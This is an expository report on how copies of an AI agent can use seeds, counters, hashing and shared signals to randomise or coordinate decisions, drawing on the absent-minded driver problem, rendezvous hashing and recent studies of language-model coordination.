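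When the researchers restored the stored results to the same state, the runs with reuse also repeated exactly. The server's memory thus acts as a private field that influences the output but does not appear in the context. A branch that reuses its parent's stored results can diverge from a later replay that recomputes everything, even if both have the same context, the same seed and no token sampling.

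## One agent facing the same decision twice without remembering

Copies that run one after another can also face the same decision without knowing whether it has come up before. Suppose a data migration pauses twice, and each time the software starts a fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt, to decide whether to stop or continue. The migration should stop at the second pause, but neither copy can tell which pause it has reached.

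Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at an exit the driver cannot remember whether another one came before. A fixed plan must therefore name the same action for both. Always exiting yields 0 and always driving on yields 1, so no fixed plan leads home.

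Piccione and Rubinstein also mention the game theorist Isbell's (1957) older reading of such problems, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act at different times on simple instructions. The course slides *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describe a player who sends two proxies with the same strategy, neither of whom knows whether the other has already arrived. Both descriptions fit successive copies of a model better than they fit most drivers.

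### One draw for the trip or one at each exit

So far, this report has used "mixed strategy" for any plan that assigns probabilities to actions. For a sequence of decisions, game theorists use the term only when the agent picks a complete plan at random before the first decision. An agent that stores one timestamp and reuses it plays a mixed strategy in this sense. In a behavioural strategy, the agent makes a new random draw at each decision, which it can do by reading a new timestamp each time if the readings are independent.

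Kuhn's theorem, from 1953, states that one draw that selects a whole plan is equivalent to a fresh draw at each decision for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what they knew or did. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and after A between C and D. One draw might select "A, then C" with probability 30%, "A, then D" with 30% and B with 40%. Fresh draws give the same probabilities if the agent chooses A with probability 60% and then C with 50%. This works because the agent remembers at the second decision that it chose A. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) proves the result through an intermediate kind of strategy, in which each decision point has its own independent random device.

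The equivalence fails in both directions for the absent-minded driver. A single draw between the two fixed plans never leads home, while a fresh draw at each intersection sometimes does, unless the driver always takes the same action. But fresh draws cannot reproduce an even split between the disastrous area and the motel, because some trips would end at home.

An agent that forgets its earlier choice can sometimes do better by reusing a seed than by drawing again. Suppose it hides a key in one of two folders, forgets which, and later has to name the folder. Independent draws make it right half the time, while using one stored seed for both decisions makes it right every time, and an attacker without the seed still has to guess. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* makes the general point that a mixed strategy can contain information that the player's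 memory does not.

Isbell worked out when a single decision maker can gain from fresh draws, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof. If the agent can meet each decision only once, its expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the available actions, so it can always choose the best action without a draw and lose nothing. The driver, however, can meet the same decision twice in one trip. The expected payoff then depends on the square of the probability of driving on, and the best probability may lie between 0 and 1.

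### What each kind of seed is worth

Let p be the probability that the driver drives on at an exit. With independent draws, the trip ends at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p², so:

value = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. On average, three of every nine trips end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel. A fair coin is almost as good, with a value of 1.25.

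If the seed is the same at both exits, the agent makes the same choice at both and never gets home. Its expected payoff is then p, the probability of driving on, so it should always drive on and collect 1. Hashing the date therefore gains the agent nothing here.

A seed may also repeat only some of the time, as when two copies happen to read the same clock tick. If it repeats with probability q and the draws are otherwise independent, the value is:

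value = qp + (1 − q)(4p − 3p²) = (4 − 3q)p − 3(1 − q)p²

Setting the slope to zero gives:

best p = (4 − 3q) / (6(1 − q))

best value = (4 − 3q)² / (12(1 − q))

These formulas hold up to q = 2/3, where the best p reaches 1. Above that, the agent should always drive on, for a value of 1. At q = 1/3, the agent should drive on with probability 3/4, for a value of 1.125. If it overlooks the repeats and keeps p at 2/3, the value is (4 − 2q)/3. This is less than 1 once q exceeds 1/2, so the agent would then do better to ignore the seed and always drive on.

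A seed that always changes between exits can beat independent draws. Suppose a counter goes up by one between the exits, and the agent drives on if the count is odd and turns off if it is even. If the count is odd at the first exit, the agent drives on, turns off at the second and gets home, for a payoff of 4. If it is even at the first exit, the agent turns off there and gets 0. The average payoff is 2 if the count is equally likely to start odd or even.

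Landsburg's (2010) blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* uses a version where getting home scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0. A driver who decides by a fresh coin flip at each exit gets home 25% of the time. A reader suggested putting a coin on the passenger seat, either side up. If it shows heads, the driver turns it over and drives on, and if it shows tails, the driver exits. This raises the chance of getting home to 50%.

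In *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem*, Cabello and Calsamiglia (2005) prove that the maximum expected payoff is 2 as long as nothing distinguishes the exits. If each exit has an instruction waiting, even if the driver never reaches it, the chance of "drive on" must be the same at both. The pair "drive on, exit" must therefore be as likely as "exit, drive on", and these two pairs yield 2 on average. Driving on twice yields 1 and exiting twice yields 0, so no mixture can exceed 2. They reach this value with two entangled particles, one at each exit, whose measurements always give opposite results.

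Kak (2017), in *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux*, considers it unfair to compare this with independent coins, because the particles are an extra resource. If the driver may use extra resources, counting the exits is simpler and gives the best possible result. An agent that knows the counter starts at 1 drives on at 1, exits at 2 and gets 4 every time. A clock also works if the agent knows when the trip began and how long it takes to reach each exit. Another of Landsburg's readers proposed carrying a single coin. At each exit, the driver checks for the coin, throws it out of the window and drives on if it is there, and turns off if it is not.

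The following table compares a simple parity rule with the best rule for each kind of seed.

| Number at the second exit | Value of "drive on if odd" | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| same as at the first | 0.5 | 1 |
| independent of the first | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| one higher, start unknown | 2 | 2 |
| one higher, start known | 4 if the start is odd, 0 if even | 4 |

The first three rows assume that odd and even numbers are equally likely. With a clock that shows seconds, which row applies can depend on the travel time between the exits. If the agent always takes exactly 601 seconds between them, the parity flips and the rule is worth 2. If it takes 600 seconds, the parity repeats and the same rule is worth 0.5.

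Piccione and Rubinstein exclude external memory aids from their problem, and a changing seed comes close to being one. Even a pseudo-random generator can serve as one because, as Cabello and Calsamiglia point out, a driver who knows its seed could recognise each exit by the number generated there. A software agent has no reason to exclude such aids. If its context shows how far a job has progressed, it should use that information as memory instead of choosing at random.

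Some fields give only a weak clue. Wei Dai works through an example with labels in the comments on his LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*. With other numbers from the same discussion, the label is X at both exits on 40% of trips, Y at both on another 40%, and X and then Y on the remaining 20%. An agent that drives on at X and exits at Y averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, which is less than the 1.33 it would get by ignoring the label. Its best strategy combines the label with an independent draw, driving on with probability 8/9 at X and 4/9 at Y, which averages 1.42.

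### Whether to follow a seed the agent can see

Suppose the agent has independent seeds and the rule "exit if the seed is divisible by 3, otherwise drive on". At an exit, it reads the seed 4128, which is divisible by 3. Under the rule it should exit, but nothing forces it to comply.

The agent seems to have no reason to change its plan, because its preferences are the same and it already knew when it made the plan that it would reach an exit and read some number there. But it can now ask which exit it has reached. In nine trips it reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times, so it should believe with probability 9/15, or 3/5, that it is at the first.

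Piccione and Rubinstein then let the driver choose a new p for this exit and any later one. If this is the first exit, the trip is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If it is the second, the driver gets 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3p on average:

value at an exit = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the original p = 2/3. The driver therefore wants to exit more often than planned. But a driver who makes this change at every exit averages only 1 per trip instead of 4/3.

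The revised plan also changes the belief it was based on, because a driver who exits more often reaches the second exit less often. Only p = 4/9 is still the best choice when the driver reconsiders it at an exit, and it is worth 1.19 per trip. In Piccione and Rubinstein's terms, it is the only time-consistent plan, but it is not optimal.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics from the same year, Piccione and Rubinstein turn this into a test for a computer program. At each exit, the program calculates the rational strategy and lets the driver type Y to carry it out or N to replace the program with one that drives on with some other fixed probability. A driver who trusts the program should always type Y. But if it recommends driving on with probability 2/3, typing N looks better for every replacement probability between 0 and 2/3. An agent that considers rewriting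 its procedure halfway through a job is in much the same position.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that there is no paradox. On their account, the driver at one exit decides only what to do there. The same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but the driver cannot control that decision from here and has to take it as given. If the driver drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the two options now compare as follows:

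exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Since both are worth the same, the driver cannot gain by departing from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had also analysed this approach and proved that every optimal plan passes its test. They disagree that this approach is the only correct one. They think a driver who changes the plan at one exit may expect to do the same at the next.

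As Wei Dai notes, several plans can pass the test when only one of them is best. Aumann and colleagues therefore have the driver coordinate the two choices at the planning stage.

The tie also creates a practical problem, because an indifferent driver has no particular reason to follow its random number. An agent that breaks every tie by driving on gets 1, and one that always exits gets 0. The agent averages 4/3 only if it follows its numbers at both exits, although at each exit considered alone it would lose nothing by ignoring them. The reason to follow the numbers therefore has to come from the plan as a whole, which is an argument for fixing the procedure in the prompt.

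When the seed repeats, the agent seems to have a reason to disobey it. Suppose the agent uses the date as its seed and has planned to drive on. It is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 and driving on only 1. But the copy at the other exit sees the same date and can reason the same way. If both exit, the agent leaves at the first exit and gets 0. And if it expects to exit every time, it knows that this must be the first exit, so it should drive on. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz calls a decision unstable when choosing one option makes another preferable. On one interpretation of the driver's problem, he finds that the instability remains even if the driver may randomise.

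If a counter flips between odd and even from one exit to the next, an agent with the rule "drive on if odd" does strictly better by following it at each exit, provided it also follows it at the other. If the agent reads an odd number, it must be at the first exit, because it can reach the second only with an even number. Driving on then gives a payoff of 4, and exiting gives 0. If it reads an even number, it is equally likely to be at either exit. Exiting is worth 2 on average, and driving on is worth 1, because even from the first exit the agent would read an odd number at the next one and drive on to the motel. The agent would still be tempted to reverse the rule for the rest of the trip if it could, because after an even number that would seem to be worth 2.5 rather than 2.

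This counter also gives a practical meaning to an idea in Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), which treats the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may act first. In one equilibrium, both drive on with probability 2/3. In another, one always exits and the other always drives on, for an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver cannot achieve this. The driver cannot tell which of the two agents is acting, but can use whether the counter is odd or even to distinguish them.

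### Counting trips or counting exits

The same plan is worth 4/3 before the trip and 8/5 at an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver would accept 4/3 at the bar to call off the trip but refuse the same offer at the first exit, although nothing unexpected has happened.

The gap arises because the average over visits counts a trip twice if it continues past the first exit. Nine trips earn 12 in total, or 4/3 per trip. Six of them continue past the first exit and include two visits each, while the other three include one, which makes 15 visits. If the driver records the trip's final payoff at every visit, the records add up to 24, or 8/5 per visit.

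Counting visits can be the right method for bets that come up at every exit. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, gives an example in which a car drives on with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. A passenger can buy a $30 ticket at every exit the car reaches, and each ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so a single ticket loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys at every exit loses $30 on half the trips, loses $60 on a quarter and gains $140 on the remaining quarter. The average is a gain of $5, because only trips on which the passenger buys two tickets can win.

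Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox depends on this way of counting. He compares it with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake someone once or twice, and the sleeper forgets each waking. "Thirders" count wakings and give the one-waking outcome a probability of 1/3, while "halfers" give it 1/2, the same as the coin toss. According to Schwarz, the driver's paradox disappears for halfers. If each trip counts once, no matter how many exits the driver reaches, the nine trips average 4/3 at the exit as well.

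Halfer beliefs can also lead to losing bets. Piccione and Rubinstein describe someone who is equally likely to travel a route with one stop or a route with two, and cannot tell the stops apart. Someone who divides each route's probability among its stops gives the short route a probability of 1/2, so a bet that wins $1.10 on the short route and loses $1 on the long one looks attractive. If the bet is offered at every stop, the person wins $1.10 or loses $2, for an average loss of 45 cents. The planning-stage calculation avoids this dispute for the patrol agent and others that follow a fixed procedure, because it requires no belief about which exit the agent has reached.

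### What the probability ranges over

Once the agent has read 4128, the rule is certain to give "exit", so it would be odd to say that the agent exits here with probability 1/3. The calculations above do not require this, because none of their probabilities refers to the number the agent can see. The 3/5 concerns the agent's position, and the 1/3 and 2/3 concern the number at the other exit, which the agent has either not seen yet or forgotten.

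In the plan, 1/3 is the share of possible seeds that the rule assigns to "exit". Wei Dai explicitly writes the strategy as a function that takes a string and returns "exit" or "continue". The agent receives a separate string at each exit, and the function's value is the average payoff over all pairs of strings. The best function returns "exit" for one third of the strings, no matter which third. The function is deterministic, so the agent chooses between functions, and each string only determines which action the chosen function returns.

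The rule has to assign "exit" to one third of the seeds that actually occur. Assigning it to exactly one third of all possible times doesn't guarantee this, as the patrol requests sent on the minute showed. If the agent always reaches the first exit at the start of a minute, the time in seconds is always divisible by 3, so the agent exits there on every trip and gets 0.

Even when the agent drives on for the same share of numbers, its payoff depends on how the numbers at the two exits are related. If it drives on for two thirds of all numbers, its average payoff is 2/3 when the numbers repeat and 4/3 when they are independent. When the numbers are consecutive and the start is unknown, the average is 5/3, taken over three equally likely cases. If the first number has remainder 0, the agent leaves at the first exit and gets 0. Remainder 1 is followed by remainder 2, so the agent drives past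 both exits to the motel and gets 1. Remainder 2 is followed by remainder 0, so the agent takes the second exit home and gets 4.

Kak gets the same 5/3 by making the three destinations equally likely, but his driver exits with probability 1/3 at the first exit and 1/2 at the second. The driver must therefore know which exit is which, and could use that knowledge to go home every time. The counter produces the same mixture without revealing the exit in advance.

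The agent also needs a source of independent numbers. A reader of Wei Dai's post compares the driver with a forgetful worker who has to paint two thirds of a batch of marbles red. The worker can use a pseudo-random generator if the generator keeps its state between marbles. A forgetful agent that derives its seed from context likewise needs something outside itself, such as a clock or a ticket system, to change between decisions.

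The driver's payoff does not depend on whether these procedures are truly random, and on a stricter view none of them is. Independent digits from a published table give an expected payoff of 4/3 if the driver has no idea where in the table the trip begins, because nobody is trying to outguess the driver. Cabello and Calsamiglia use quantum measurements because, in classical physics, the state of the coin and the device that tosses it fix the result in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein also argue that a definition of rational behaviour should not take random devices for granted.

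Someone who knows the rule and both numbers can work out the outcome without averaging over possibilities. If the number is 4129 at the first exit and 4130 at the second, the remainders are 1 and 2, and the trip ends at the motel.

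## Copies that must divide tasks or agree on one

Copies that run side by side often have to share out work. Suppose ten copies of an agent have ten log files to check, each copy can check one, and they cannot exchange messages. If all ten calculate the choice from the date, they check one file ten times and leave nine unread. If each copy has an independent private seed, it misses a given file with probability 0.9, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. On average they cover:

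10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 6.5 files

If ten copies each pick one of ten files independently and uniformly at random, the chance that they cover all ten is 10!/10¹⁰, about 1 in 2,800. Covering every file takes about 29 such draws on average.

If the copies are numbered 1 to 10, copy i can take file i, and together they cover all ten files every time. If each copy instead hashes its number and takes the remainder after division by 10, different numbers can give the same remainder. With a typical hash function, the copies then cover only about 6.5 files, as they would with random draws. They also leave the same files unread every time, because the numbers and the function don't change, whereas fresh random draws would miss different files each time.

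Exact division matters most when small errors build up. *Theory of Scene* includes tests in GovSim, a game in which agents share a pool of up to 100 units. In each round they remove some units, and the remainder doubles, up to that limit. With 100 agents, the pool survives if half of them take one unit per round and the others take none. The rule "even numbers take one" achieves this exactly. Independent coin flips also remove 50 units on average, but a single round that removes 55 leaves 45, which doubles to only 90. Even if the agents then take exactly 50 each round, the pool shrinks to 80, 60 and 20, and is empty in the fifth round.

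### Dividing by rank

Real identifiers rarely run from 1 to 10, but if every copy knows the full list, each can sort it, find its own position and take the task at that position. Hashing the identifiers before sorting shuffles the order, and including the date in the hash gives each copy a different task from day to day.

The table shows four copies of the patrol agent with tickets 5003, 5007, 5011 and 5012. The hash is (1,009 × ticket + 77) mod 3,607. The last three columns give the server each rule selects.

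| Ticket | Hash | Remainder of the ticket | Remainder of the hash | Rank of the hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5003 | 1,911 | D | D | B |
| 5007 | 2,340 | D | A | C |
| 5011 | 2,769 | D | B | D |
| 5012 | 171 | A | D | A |

The ticket remainders cover two servers, the hash remainders cover three, and the ranks cover all four. Ranking works only if every copy has the same list. If the list held by the copy with ticket 5003 is missing 5012, that copy ranks itself first and also goes to server A, which leaves B unguarded.

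A related method, rendezvous hashing, works better when copies are added or removed. Thaler and Ravishankar (1998) developed it in *Using Name-Based Mappings to Increase Hit Rates* for web caches, where many clients have to agree on which of several identical servers should hold a page. Each client hashes the page's name together with each server's name and goes to the server with the highest result. Clients that know the same servers and use the same hash function agree without exchanging messages.

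Copies can divide files among themselves by taking the place of the servers. For each file, every copy calculates a score for every copy and takes the file if its own score is highest. Suppose the scores for one file are 31 for copy 1, 77 for copy 2 and 52 for copy 3. Copy 2 takes the file, and if it drops out, copy 3 takes over. Copies 1 and 3 keep the files they already had, because the highest scores for those files have not changed.

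Thaler and Ravishankar prove that when one of m servers drops out, at least 1/m of evenly divided objects must move. If one of ten copies drops out, rendezvous hashing moves only this minimum, a tenth of the files, on average. A rule that hashes each file's name, divides by the number of copies and uses the remainder to choose a copy would move 90% of the files.

Rendezvous hashing assigns each file to exactly one copy of the agent, but some copies may get several files and others none. With ten files and ten copies, an average of only 6.5 copies get any work. The method therefore suits thousands of small tasks, while ranking is better when each copy should take one task.

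### Why identical copies need a difference

Without identifiers or randomness, identical copies may be unable to divide tasks. Suppose two identical machines run the same deterministic program in step. They start in the same state and send each other the same message, so they also reach the same next state. This repeats at every step, so neither machine can go first unless the other does too. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors in a symmetrical network cannot break the symmetry deterministically. *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* describes asymmetry in the network itself and random bits as two ways around her argument.

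With random bits, each machine can flip a coin and send the result to the other. If the results differ, the machine with heads goes first; otherwise, they flip again. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. With identifiers, they can settle the order immediately by letting the machine with the lower number go first.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) extends the coin method to n copies. Each copy draws k random bits and sends them to the others, and the copies then rank the strings. This works if all the strings differ, which is the birthday problem again, with 2ᵏ possible strings instead of clock ticks. For ten copies, the probability that all the strings differ is 84% with 8 bits and 99.93% with 16. Patil and colleagues prove that no other method does better with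 the same number of bits, because two copies with equal strings act alike and collide.

To divide tasks without overlap, the copies have to see one another's strings. If ten copies each use a version 4 UUID that only they can read to pick one of ten files, they choose independently and cover 6.5 files on average. If the dispatcher lists all ten UUIDs in every prompt, the copies can rank them and each take the file that matches its own rank, which covers all ten.

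Patil and colleagues tested this on small neural networks that learned by trial and error in the XOR game, where two players get a reward only if they choose different actions. Most of the standard methods had all players use one shared network. The players never differed when the networks always took their most likely action. When the networks sampled their actions instead, the players differed half the time with two players and two actions, and 22% of the time with three players and three actions, as expected by chance (3!/3³). Networks that ranked shared random numbers succeeded every time, as did networks that acted one after another in a fixed order. Unstructured noise, produced by switching off random parts of the network, did no better than sampling.

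The networks had to learn to use the ranks from rewards alone, which limited them. A pair trained on three actions scored zero when a third player joined, and training with five players failed. An agent given the ranking rule in its prompt does not have to learn it from rewards.

### Labels that models do not use

A label breaks the symmetry only if the copies know how to use it, and the "Leader" and "Follower" in *Theory of Scene* did not. *Theory of Scene* proposes adding instructions to put the targets in an order that both agents can work out, and to take a share according to the label. The table shows how often two agents with these instructions succeeded in taking eight targets within ten steps.

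| Difference between the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% |

The paper concludes from such results that randomness cannot replace a distinction between the agents. But the first row reflects the models' poor sampling more than a limit of randomness. If two agents without labels picked uniformly among the remaining targets, they would collide with probability 1/8 with eight targets left, 1/6 with six, 1/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They would need 5.7 steps on average, compared with four for a perfect division. They would finish in four steps only 27% of the time, but within ten steps 98% of the time. Independent private seeds can therefore work nearly as well as labels when the only consequence of a collision is a retry.

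*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested thirteen models against copies of themselves in about 53,000 games. The copies knew they were playing the same model, and they each moved once, simultaneously. In the two-player games, each copy stated a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from the two answers, so models were not penalized for being unable to sample. In games that reward the copies for choosing different actions, a score of 0 corresponds to the equilibrium in which players randomize independently, 1 to the best joint outcome and −1 to the worst.

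In these games, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5. When there are two actions and copies are rewarded only for differing, such a score means they would differ less than a quarter of the time. The models could have scored 0 by stating 50% for each action, so their low scores here came from the plan itself.

The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies with exactly the same prompt have the same chance of each action. With two actions, they differ at most half the time however well they randomise, and differing half the time scores 0, so something must have distinguished the copies. According to the description of the method, the researchers queried them "as Players 1 and 2", but the discussion attributes collisions to the lack of a player index. The paper does not print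 the prompts. The high scores suggest that the player numbers, or the positions in the payoff table, distinguished the copies. If so, the open-weight models had the same information and made little use of it.

Larger groups did worse. The researchers tested only the open-weight models in team games with four to six interchangeable agents. When the agents had three actions instead of two, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

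### A coin that both copies can read

Sometimes the copies need to make the same choice. Suppose two users want to meet, and each has an agent that must send its user to café A or café B without contacting the other agent. The first user prefers A and the second prefers B. Their payoffs are 3 and 2 if both go to A, 2 and 3 if both go to B, and 0 each if they go to different cafés. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes.

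If the agents draw independently, in equilibrium each picks its own user's favourite with probability 3/5. The second agent then expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from café A and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from café B, so it cannot gain by changing its plan, and neither can the first. The users meet only 48% of the time, and each user gets 1.2 on average.

The agents do much better with a shared field such as the date. If both choose A on even dates and B on odd dates, the users always meet and average about 2.5 each. An ordinary year has 186 odd dates and 179 even ones, so the second user averages 2.51 and the first 2.49. Always choosing A would also bring the users together, but the first would get 3 every time and the second only 2.

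The date rule is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow theirs. If μ(a) is the probability that the signal recommends the combination of actions a, and uᵢ is the payoff of player i, the condition is:

Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

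Here aᵢ is the action recommended to player i, bᵢ is any alternative, and the sum runs over the possible recommendations a₋ᵢ to the others. On an even date, the second agent gets 2 for its user if it follows the rule and 0 if it goes to B alone, so it follows the rule. On an odd date, the first agent is in the same position.

The agents need not all see the same signal. Suppose two agents can each yield or hold firm. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both hold firm, each gets 0. A shared coin that decides who yields gives each an average of 4.5. A dispatcher can do better by choosing with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", and telling each agent only its own part. An agent told to yield expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from holding firm. An agent told to hold firm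 knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 instead of 6. Both therefore follow their instructions, and each averages 5. The date cannot replace the dispatcher because both agents see it and could work out each other's instructions, and an agent that knew the other would yield would always hold firm.

The copies must also read the shared field correctly. If ten copies have to agree and each follows the rule without error 95% of the time, all ten follow it only about 60% of the time. Even without errors, the even-and-odd rule usually sends two agents to different cafés if they read the date on either side of midnight or in time zones with different dates. They still agree if, for example, one reads the 31st and the other the 1st, since both are odd.

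### Settling on the same field and rule

The date helps only if both agents use it in the same way, so they must still coordinate on a rule for choosing the café. One might use the date and the other a hash of the request, or both might use the date but read "even" differently. If each agent independently uses "even means A" with probability r and the opposite rule otherwise, the users meet with probability r² + (1 − r)². At r = 0.9 that is 82%, for an average payoff of 2.05. At r = 0.5 it is 50%, no better than flipping separate coins.

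People often solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. When two people win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100, they often pick 1, 50 or 100.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how often two randomly chosen answers match and multiplied this by the number of options, so evenly spread answers score about 1 and perfect agreement with five options scores 5. When told to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, while Llama models scored 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14 with answers pooled within each family. A mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models agreed less often,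 and people clearly did better than this group on the same questions.

The models often chose different options from people. Among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing another person's answer, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. Among five times of the week, people who wanted to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. When told to answer as a person from Nottingham, the models nearly all chose Saturday night and scored 4.74.

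More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote longer justifications that ended in an arbitrary habit, such as taking the first option in the list. The first option is a reasonable focal point if every copy sees the same list, but the researchers had shuffled the options. *Theory of Scene* measured the effect of list order on agents that had labels but no instructions for dividing targets. When the agents had to pick the same target, they succeeded in 96.7% of episodes if both saw the targets in the same order and in none if one saw the list in reverse. When they had to pick different targets, reversing one agent's list raised success from 40.7% to 94.7%.

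The order of a list can thus act as a private field without anyone intending it. A rule such as "remainder 0 means the first option" is safe only if the copies first sort the options in a way they can all reproduce, such as alphabetically. Rendezvous hashing avoids this problem because it scores each option separately, regardless of its position. If the agents hash the date with the name of each café and choose the highest score, they agree even if their lists are in different orders. Some internet routing protocols use this method so that senders and receivers independently find the same meeting point.

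Models also tend to treat arbitrary rules as obvious. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is by switching a light on or off. The other player guesses the animal, and both gain 10 points if the guess is right or lose 10 if it is wrong. If the first player instead uses 5 points to reveal the animal, a net gain of 5 is guaranteed, so signalling is better only if the partner reads the signal correctly more than 75% of the time. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Gemini recognised that the choice was arbitrary but still relied on what it considered the usual reading, and GPT-5.2 called its own reading natural.

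Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made this worse. GPT-5.2 had revealed the animal in about 75% of trials, but did so in only about 5% once it was told. In the rest, it switched the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. A copy of the same model is a reliable partner only if the model chooses the same convention each time, and knowing that its partner is a copy does not make it do so.

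Written principles can help copies coordinate. When Hayler and colleagues gave both players a shared set of general rules for coordination, the players consistently chose the safe option worth 5 points. But a principle against arbitrary conventions can backfire when the copies need one. In the same-target task from *Theory of Scene*, agents with a self-check based on this approach succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for agents without it, because they kept rejecting arbitrary choices.

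Writing down the convention itself is more direct. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues did this in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. They gave coding agents human players' conventions in plain language, and the agents worked better with an unfamiliar Hanabi program than earlier methods did. For the two cafés, two sentences in both prompts would be enough: "Take today's date in UTC. If the day of the month is even, choose the café whose name comes first alphabetically, and otherwise choose the other."

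## How well someone who knows the input can predict the choice

A stranger who had read either user's prompt could use the date rule to work out which café the two users will go to. This may be harmless for a meeting, but the patrol agent has to keep an attacker from predicting which server it will inspect. How well it succeeds depends on what the attacker knows about the seed and the rule.

### From full knowledge to partial knowledge

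An attacker who has the full context and the rule can repeat the calculation and predict which server the agent will inspect, however good the hash function is. The prediction can be wrong only when the agent makes a mistake, so if the agent miscalculates 5% of its draws, the attacker is right at least 95% of the time.

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, because an agent has few plausible rules to choose from. Suppose the context offers five fields, the agent might use any of five extraction methods, and it can assign four remainders to four servers in 24 ways. An attacker who has the contexts of past requests and knows which servers the agent inspected can test all 600 possible procedures. A wrong procedure matches each past inspection about a quarter of the time, so an average of 0.6 wrong procedures would match all of five inspections, and 0.01 would match all of eight.

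The attacker can instead run the same model on the same context. In the earlier K7Q2 example, a few dozen reruns would show that most copies inspect server B, and an attacker who guessed B would be right 80% of the time.

An attacker who knows only part of the context has to guess the rest. If y is what the attacker sees and a is a server, the best guess is right with probability:

chance of a correct guess = Σ P(y) × max P(a | y)

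The sum is over everything the attacker might see, and the maximum is over the four servers. The conditional min-entropy of the draw is minus the base-2 logarithm of this chance. This entropy cannot exceed the conditional min-entropy of the seed, because anyone who guesses the seed can calculate the server. An attacker with a 1 in 3 chance of guessing the seed therefore has at least a 1 in 3 chance of naming the server.

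The leftover hash lemma gives an upper limit on how well an attacker can predict the choice, even if the attacker knows which hash function the developer picked from the family. If such an attacker is missing 10 bits of the seed, their chance of naming the server is at most 28.1% on average.

### Three possible seconds

The person who sends the patrol request knows when it left and roughly how long it takes to arrive. Suppose this leaves three equally likely seconds, and the agent hashes the second to choose a server. The attacker can hash all three. They all lead to the same server with probability 1/16, and the attacker is then certain. Two of the three agree with probability 9/16, and naming the server they share is right two times in three. With probability 6/16 they lead to three different servers, and a guess is right one time in three. In total:

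1/16 × 1 + 9/16 × 2/3 + 6/16 × 1/3 = 9/16 = 56%

An attacker who didn't know the time would guess the agent's choice correctly in 25% of cases. But the attacker only has to find a server that the agent will not inspect. Three seeds lead to at most three servers, so there is always at least one that the attacker can strike without failing.

| Equally likely seeds | Attacker names the inspected server | Attack succeeds |
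|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 90.0% |
| very many | about 25% | about 75% |

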